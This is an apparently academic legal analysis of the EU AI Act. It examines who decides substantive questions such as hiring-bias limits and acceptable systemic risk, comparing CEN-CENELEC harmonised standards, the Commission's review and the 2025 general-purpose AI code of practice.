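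Yet even a standard that everyone follows leaves open the questions it does not address. EN 18286 deals with governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Two companies could follow it exactly and sell hiring programs with opposite policies on the 200 applicants. Following it would not give either company a presumption of compliance with Article 10, which the standard does not cover.

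If JTC 21 favours procedural standards like EN 18286, providers will still make the substantive choices. EN 18286 is weak evidence of such a preference, because Article 17 itself requires procedures. The draft cybersecurity standard goes further and, according to iTeh Standards, includes objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a security goal. Security experts can test a defence by attacking it, but no similar test shows which hiring policy is fair. JTC 21 is therefore more likely to adopt a procedural standard for bias than for security.

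The European Commission's checklist for standards contains conflicting criteria. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible, but it should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. If JTC 21 set a maximum gap between the selection rates of men and women, the standard would be clear but would arguably interpret the law. If JTC 21 merely told providers to choose a limit and record their reasons, the standard would avoid interpretation but leave the decision to providers. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was among the main problems.

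The claim that standards settle the essential choices may therefore be wrong for hiring bias. That would hardly reassure critics, because the choice would pass to a software company, which has even less right to make it than a committee in which trade unions and consumer groups take part.

Where a standard does set limits, it matters who wrote them, and outsiders cannot easily find out. JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs that person, and CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about each other's affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominate the work. The European Commission cited a questionnaire launched that March and replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and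 independents make up more than half of the experts. But the Commission holds no official statistics, and the label "independent" could cover a consultant with undisclosed clients. A headcount also does not show who does most of the drafting.

Four EU-funded organisations represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers. One of them, Small Business Standards, leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management, but limited funding restricts what the four organisations can do. The Commission's operating grants average €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation, and these have to cover standards in every field. Ebers adds that such groups can comment and propose text but cannot vote.

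The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*). In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days later, the Ombudsman nonetheless called on the Commission to make the process more open.

### Who answers for the result

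Under Article 10(6) of Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission must cite a standard that satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover. German lawyers disagree about how thoroughly the Commission must check this. The dispute began with an opinion that Dingemann and Kottmann wrote for the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs in 2020. According to Tretow, they think the Commission should compare the standard with its request, sometimes in detail, but look mainly at formal aspects, completeness and consistency. It may examine the substance more deeply if there are concrete signs of a defect, especially after a formal objection. A committee of member-state representatives must then take part.

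Dingemann and Kottmann rely on the fact that Article 10(6) does not involve that committee. They also appeal to the idea behind EU product law since 1985, that the legislature deliberately leaves technical detail to others. They argue that a full check would undermine that idea and overstretch the Commission's staff.

Gerdemann and Wöbbeking, in a commentary on Article 40 of the AI Act, start from the same reading. But they think a largely formal check of AI standards would breach EU primary law, which ranks above the Act, because these standards involve political as well as technical choices. To avoid the breach, they interpret the rules to mean that when the Commission cites a standard, it adopts the content as its own decision, and the Court of Justice can review that content in full.

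Tretow agrees with the result but considers the special treatment of AI unnecessary. Tretow reads Article 10(6) as requiring a full substantive check under all EU product laws of this type, because every technical decision involves value judgments. For example, a building standard that tries to exclude every theoretical risk protects health by restricting the economic freedom of businesses. On this reading, the Commission may trust the experts on technical details but must check more closely where a standard weighs competing values. Tretow explains the missing committee by noting that member states can start a review themselves by objecting.

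Tretow has the better argument on the wording, since the Commission can hardly know whether a standard satisfies the law without examining what it requires. The Commission's practice also supports Tretow's reading. It rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, as unsuitable for Article 17, partly because the standard and the Act used "risk" in different senses. A check for completeness might well have missed that difference. However, the Commission maintains that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content once the standard follows the correct procedure and matches the Act's requirements.

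Commentators also disagree about how far the Commission must police the procedure. Dingemann and Kottmann think that breaches of the rules on including interest groups affect EU funding, not the validity of the standard. Tretow would let the Commission refuse a standard after a serious procedural error, but the only clear cases Tretow mentions are errors in how the Commission issues and processes its request. It is therefore uncertain whether shutting out the trade unions would be enough for the Commission to refuse a standard.

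Full review would still have a limited effect, as Tretow concedes. The Court is unlikely to be strict, because the legislature deliberately kept the Act abstract to give the standards bodies room. If Article 10 does not determine how large a gap in selection rates is acceptable, judges have little basis for annulling a standard that picks a figure. The premise that no accountable public body takes responsibility is too strong, since the Commission decides whether to cite a standard and the Court can probably review that decision. But on questions the Act leaves open, neither has a legislative decision to check the standard against.

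### Safeguards and remedies

The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard before or after its citation, but the Commission decides whether to cite, restrict or remove it. Parliament has much more power over the Commission's delegated acts under the AI Act, which either Parliament or the Council can block by objecting within three months. Parliament can therefore veto the Commission's changes to non-essential parts of the Act, but not a private standard that gives content to an essential part.

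As a further safeguard, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications if the standards are missing or do not deal adequately with fundamental rights. These are the Commission's own technical rules, and they also carry a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to adopt any. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance and said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Common specifications would make a public institution responsible for the text, which answers the complaint about accountability. They would not satisfy someone who thinks the legislature must decide, because Parliament does not vote on them either.

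Ebers proposes that the legislature settle the fundamental ethical and legal questions in binding rules, and that standards only specify how those rules apply to particular applications. Ebers also proposes giving societal groups voting rights, rights of appeal and access to the technical committees, and letting people read standards free of charge for non-commercial purposes. The Court's rulings on access have since partly met the last demand. Votes for trade unions and consumer groups would make the drafting fairer, but JTC 21 would still be making choices for people who cannot vote it out. A clearer Article 10 would help the 200 job applicants more. Parliament and the Council amended that article in July 2026 but did not make its duty to address bias any more specific.

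## Whether the criticism also fits codes of practice

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from high-risk systems such as recruitment software. Article 53 requires every provider of such a model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and mitigate the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

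Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk that one of the most capable models causes large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes this risk when training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 states providers' duties in a few lines, and codes of practice under Article 56 supply the detail. The Commission's AI Office encourages and facilitates these codes, and providers may rely on one until a harmonised standard is available. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe the code as help with compliance while outside bodies develop the technical standards. If CEN and CENELEC ever write standards for these models, the criticism of standards will apply to those standards too.

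### How the 2025 code came about

The European Commission published the code for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission says 13 independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Gasiola counts more than 1,400 stakeholders, from industry, academia, civil society and copyright holders (*The GPAI Code of Practice*, Verfassungsblog, 2025).

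*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for providers of the most advanced models. The nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the chapter included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Their statement appears in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks. They explained that the Commission had appointed them and that they had revised the text over several rounds with feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. They also acknowledged "difficult trade-offs". No parliament chose these experts, but their names are public, whereas outsiders cannot easily find out who employs the experts in JTC 21.

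The companies that would have to follow the code could comment on the drafts. The American law firm Paul, Weiss observed that the final version was less detailed than the drafts about what companies' risk frameworks must contain.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the code adequately covers Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board, on which the member states sit, was to assess it separately, according to Digital Policy Alert. Both bodies have since confirmed the code is adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Parliament did not have to approve the code.

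Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures. The European Commission, which keeps updating its list, names 21 companies that signed the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta, which announced beforehand that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

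The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also impose fines. The 2026 regulation that postponed the high-risk requirements did not change the date enforcement began.

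Only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, and it supervises providers differently if they sign the code. It concentrates on whether signatories keep to the code, as the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) announced. Other providers have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests doing this with a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with those in the code. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory may withdraw at any time.

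### Codes compared with standards

| | Harmonised standard | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Experts appointed by national standards bodies | For the 2025 code, independent experts appointed by the Commission |
| Who approves it | The standards bodies adopt it, and the Commission decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal | The Commission assesses it, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion |
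| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity | A way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption |
| Who can challenge it | Parliament or a member state can object formally, and the Court of Justice can probably review the citation | Article 56 has no objection procedure, but a provider can contest a fine in court |

A company that follows the code has good evidence that it complies, but no presumption of conformity. Samwald and colleagues wrote in the code's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. In principle, the Commission could therefore decide that a company kept every commitment and still breached Article 55. That would be awkward for the Commission, because it has declared the code adequate and promised to focus on adherence.

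Outsiders have few ways to challenge the code. The EU treaties do not allow direct actions to annul opinions, so a citizens' group that thought the code too lenient would probably fail if it sued over the Commission's opinion. The Court of Justice sometimes reviews non-binding EU texts when a national court asks about them. But national authorities do not enforce Article 55, so few disputes about it are likely to begin in national courts.

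The original Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union" (European Union, 2024), which would have made codes look much more like legislation. The Act did not explain what this would mean for a company that had refused to sign. A critic could have argued that approval turned a text by appointed experts into a rule for everyone. The European Parliament and Council removed the power in July 2026, reasoning that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and confer no presumption of conformity.

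The amendment weakens the argument that the EU has delegated law-making to the code's drafters. It also removed some public control, because an implementing act would have gone to a committee of member-state representatives first, and the Court could have annulled it. Member states now have a smaller part in the ordinary assessment too, since the AI Office and the Board originally assessed a code together, whereas the Commission now does so after consulting the Board. The Commission can still set common rules under Article 56(9) if no adequate code exists, much as it can adopt common specifications in place of a standard.

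### Who decides which risks are acceptable

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not specify how much risk may remain. The code adds a rule on this. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". The company makes that determination itself, in several steps:

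1. It identifies the systemic risks of its model. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. For each of these four, it defines "tiers" of risk based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached.
3. It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. A verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough.
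4. It compares the results with its tiers, allowing a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that people might get around.
5. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, and it holds back, restricts or withdraws the model as necessary.

Before release, the company also has to send the AI Office a report with a detailed justification of its decision.

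The code contains no figure or description that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk. Measure 4.1 requires a company to justify how its criteria ensure that the risks are acceptable, which is circular unless there is an independent standard of what is acceptable. Suppose two companies build equally capable models, and tests show that each could substantially help a trained biologist, but not a beginner, to make a biological weapon. One company considers this risk unacceptable and holds its model back until its safeguards improve. The other considers the risk unacceptable only if the model could substantially help beginners, so it releases its model at once. The AI Office might find the second company's reasons unconvincing, but it could not point to a limit in the Act or the code that the company had exceeded.

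| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| Which models come under the rules? | The legislature, although the Commission can adjust the computing threshold by delegated act |
| Which dangers must a signatory always examine? | The code |
| May a signatory release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable? | The code, which forbids it |
| How much risk is acceptable? | The company |
| Were the company's reasons good enough? | The Commission, if it examines them |

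CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that providers set the acceptable level of risk themselves, but sees an advantage in making them set it beforehand, because they then can't adjust it when they want to release a model. This advantage is limited, because the code lets a company update its framework if it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. By contrast, Parliament or the Council can block the Commission from changing the computing threshold. The legislature therefore has more control over which models count as risky than over how much risk providers may take.

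The companies were already making such decisions before the code. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared Measure 4.2 with the companies' own policies, including OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The code turned this practice into a commitment that a public authority can monitor, but the companies still set the limits.

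In *Kalkar*, the German parliament had not fixed a level of risk either, but its statute required the probability of damage to be as low as possible. Officials applied that test before they licensed a plant, and a neighbour could go to court. Article 55 gives no comparable direction on how far a provider must reduce the risk, and a model needs no licence. The code often expects companies' methods to match the "state of the art", but a company could use the best available tests and still tolerate more danger than its competitors.

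### How far the criticism holds

Palumbo's objection that the systemic-risk rules may give companies and the Commission political discretion fits this example well. Gasiola, in Verfassungsblog, notes that providers apply their own acceptance criteria but calls the code a promising step. Neither invokes the German essentiality doctrine. An argument based on it would start from the right to life. Parliament should decide at least the principle for how much risk of mass harm people must live with, because that question is essential to the right. Article 55 contains no such principle, and the code lets each company choose its own.

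Defenders can reply that the legislature made the basic decision. The Commission's original proposal did not specifically address general-purpose models. As Gasiola recounts, the rules on them were added during the legislative process, after the models had attracted attention. Parliament and the Council therefore considered the matter and chose to allow these models on the market subject to duties, much as the German parliament had chosen to allow nuclear power. This answers the criticism that they ignored the question, but it does not show that they decided how safe the models must be.

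The Commission's assessment of the code helps the code's defenders less than its supervision of individual companies does. When it assessed the code in August 2025, the Commission could check whether the code covered the duties in the Act, but not whether the accepted risk was too high, because the code sets no level of acceptable risk. Supervision brings a public authority closer to the decision about how much risk to accept, because the AI Office receives each signatory's framework and its reasons for releasing a model, and the Commission can now order a recall. Companies do not need approval before release, so the outcome depends on how quickly and competently officials read the reports. The chairs of the safety chapter thought the AI Office needed many more exceptionally qualified people, and backed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100.

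Companies are also freer to reject the code than most manufacturers are to ignore a harmonised standard. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only one chapter. But a company outside the code still has to explain its measures, and the Commission suggests comparing them with the code, which makes the code the reference point. Gasiola had predicted that the code might become a regulatory benchmark even if not every company adopted it.

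The speed of technical change is the best argument for open wording. The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years, and the chairs wanted to allow emergency updates. The code does not work like a dynamic reference, because updates do not bind existing signatories automatically. The Commission will instead invite them to sign the new version. However, rapid change is a better reason for leaving tests and safeguards open than for leaving out any principle on the remaining risk. A requirement to keep that risk as low as current knowledge allows would not go out of date when a new model appeared.

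The criticism is therefore better directed at Article 55 than at the code. If a court told the Commission to disregard the code, companies would still have to mitigate systemic risks, but signatories would no longer be committed to holding back a model whose risks they themselves consider unacceptable.
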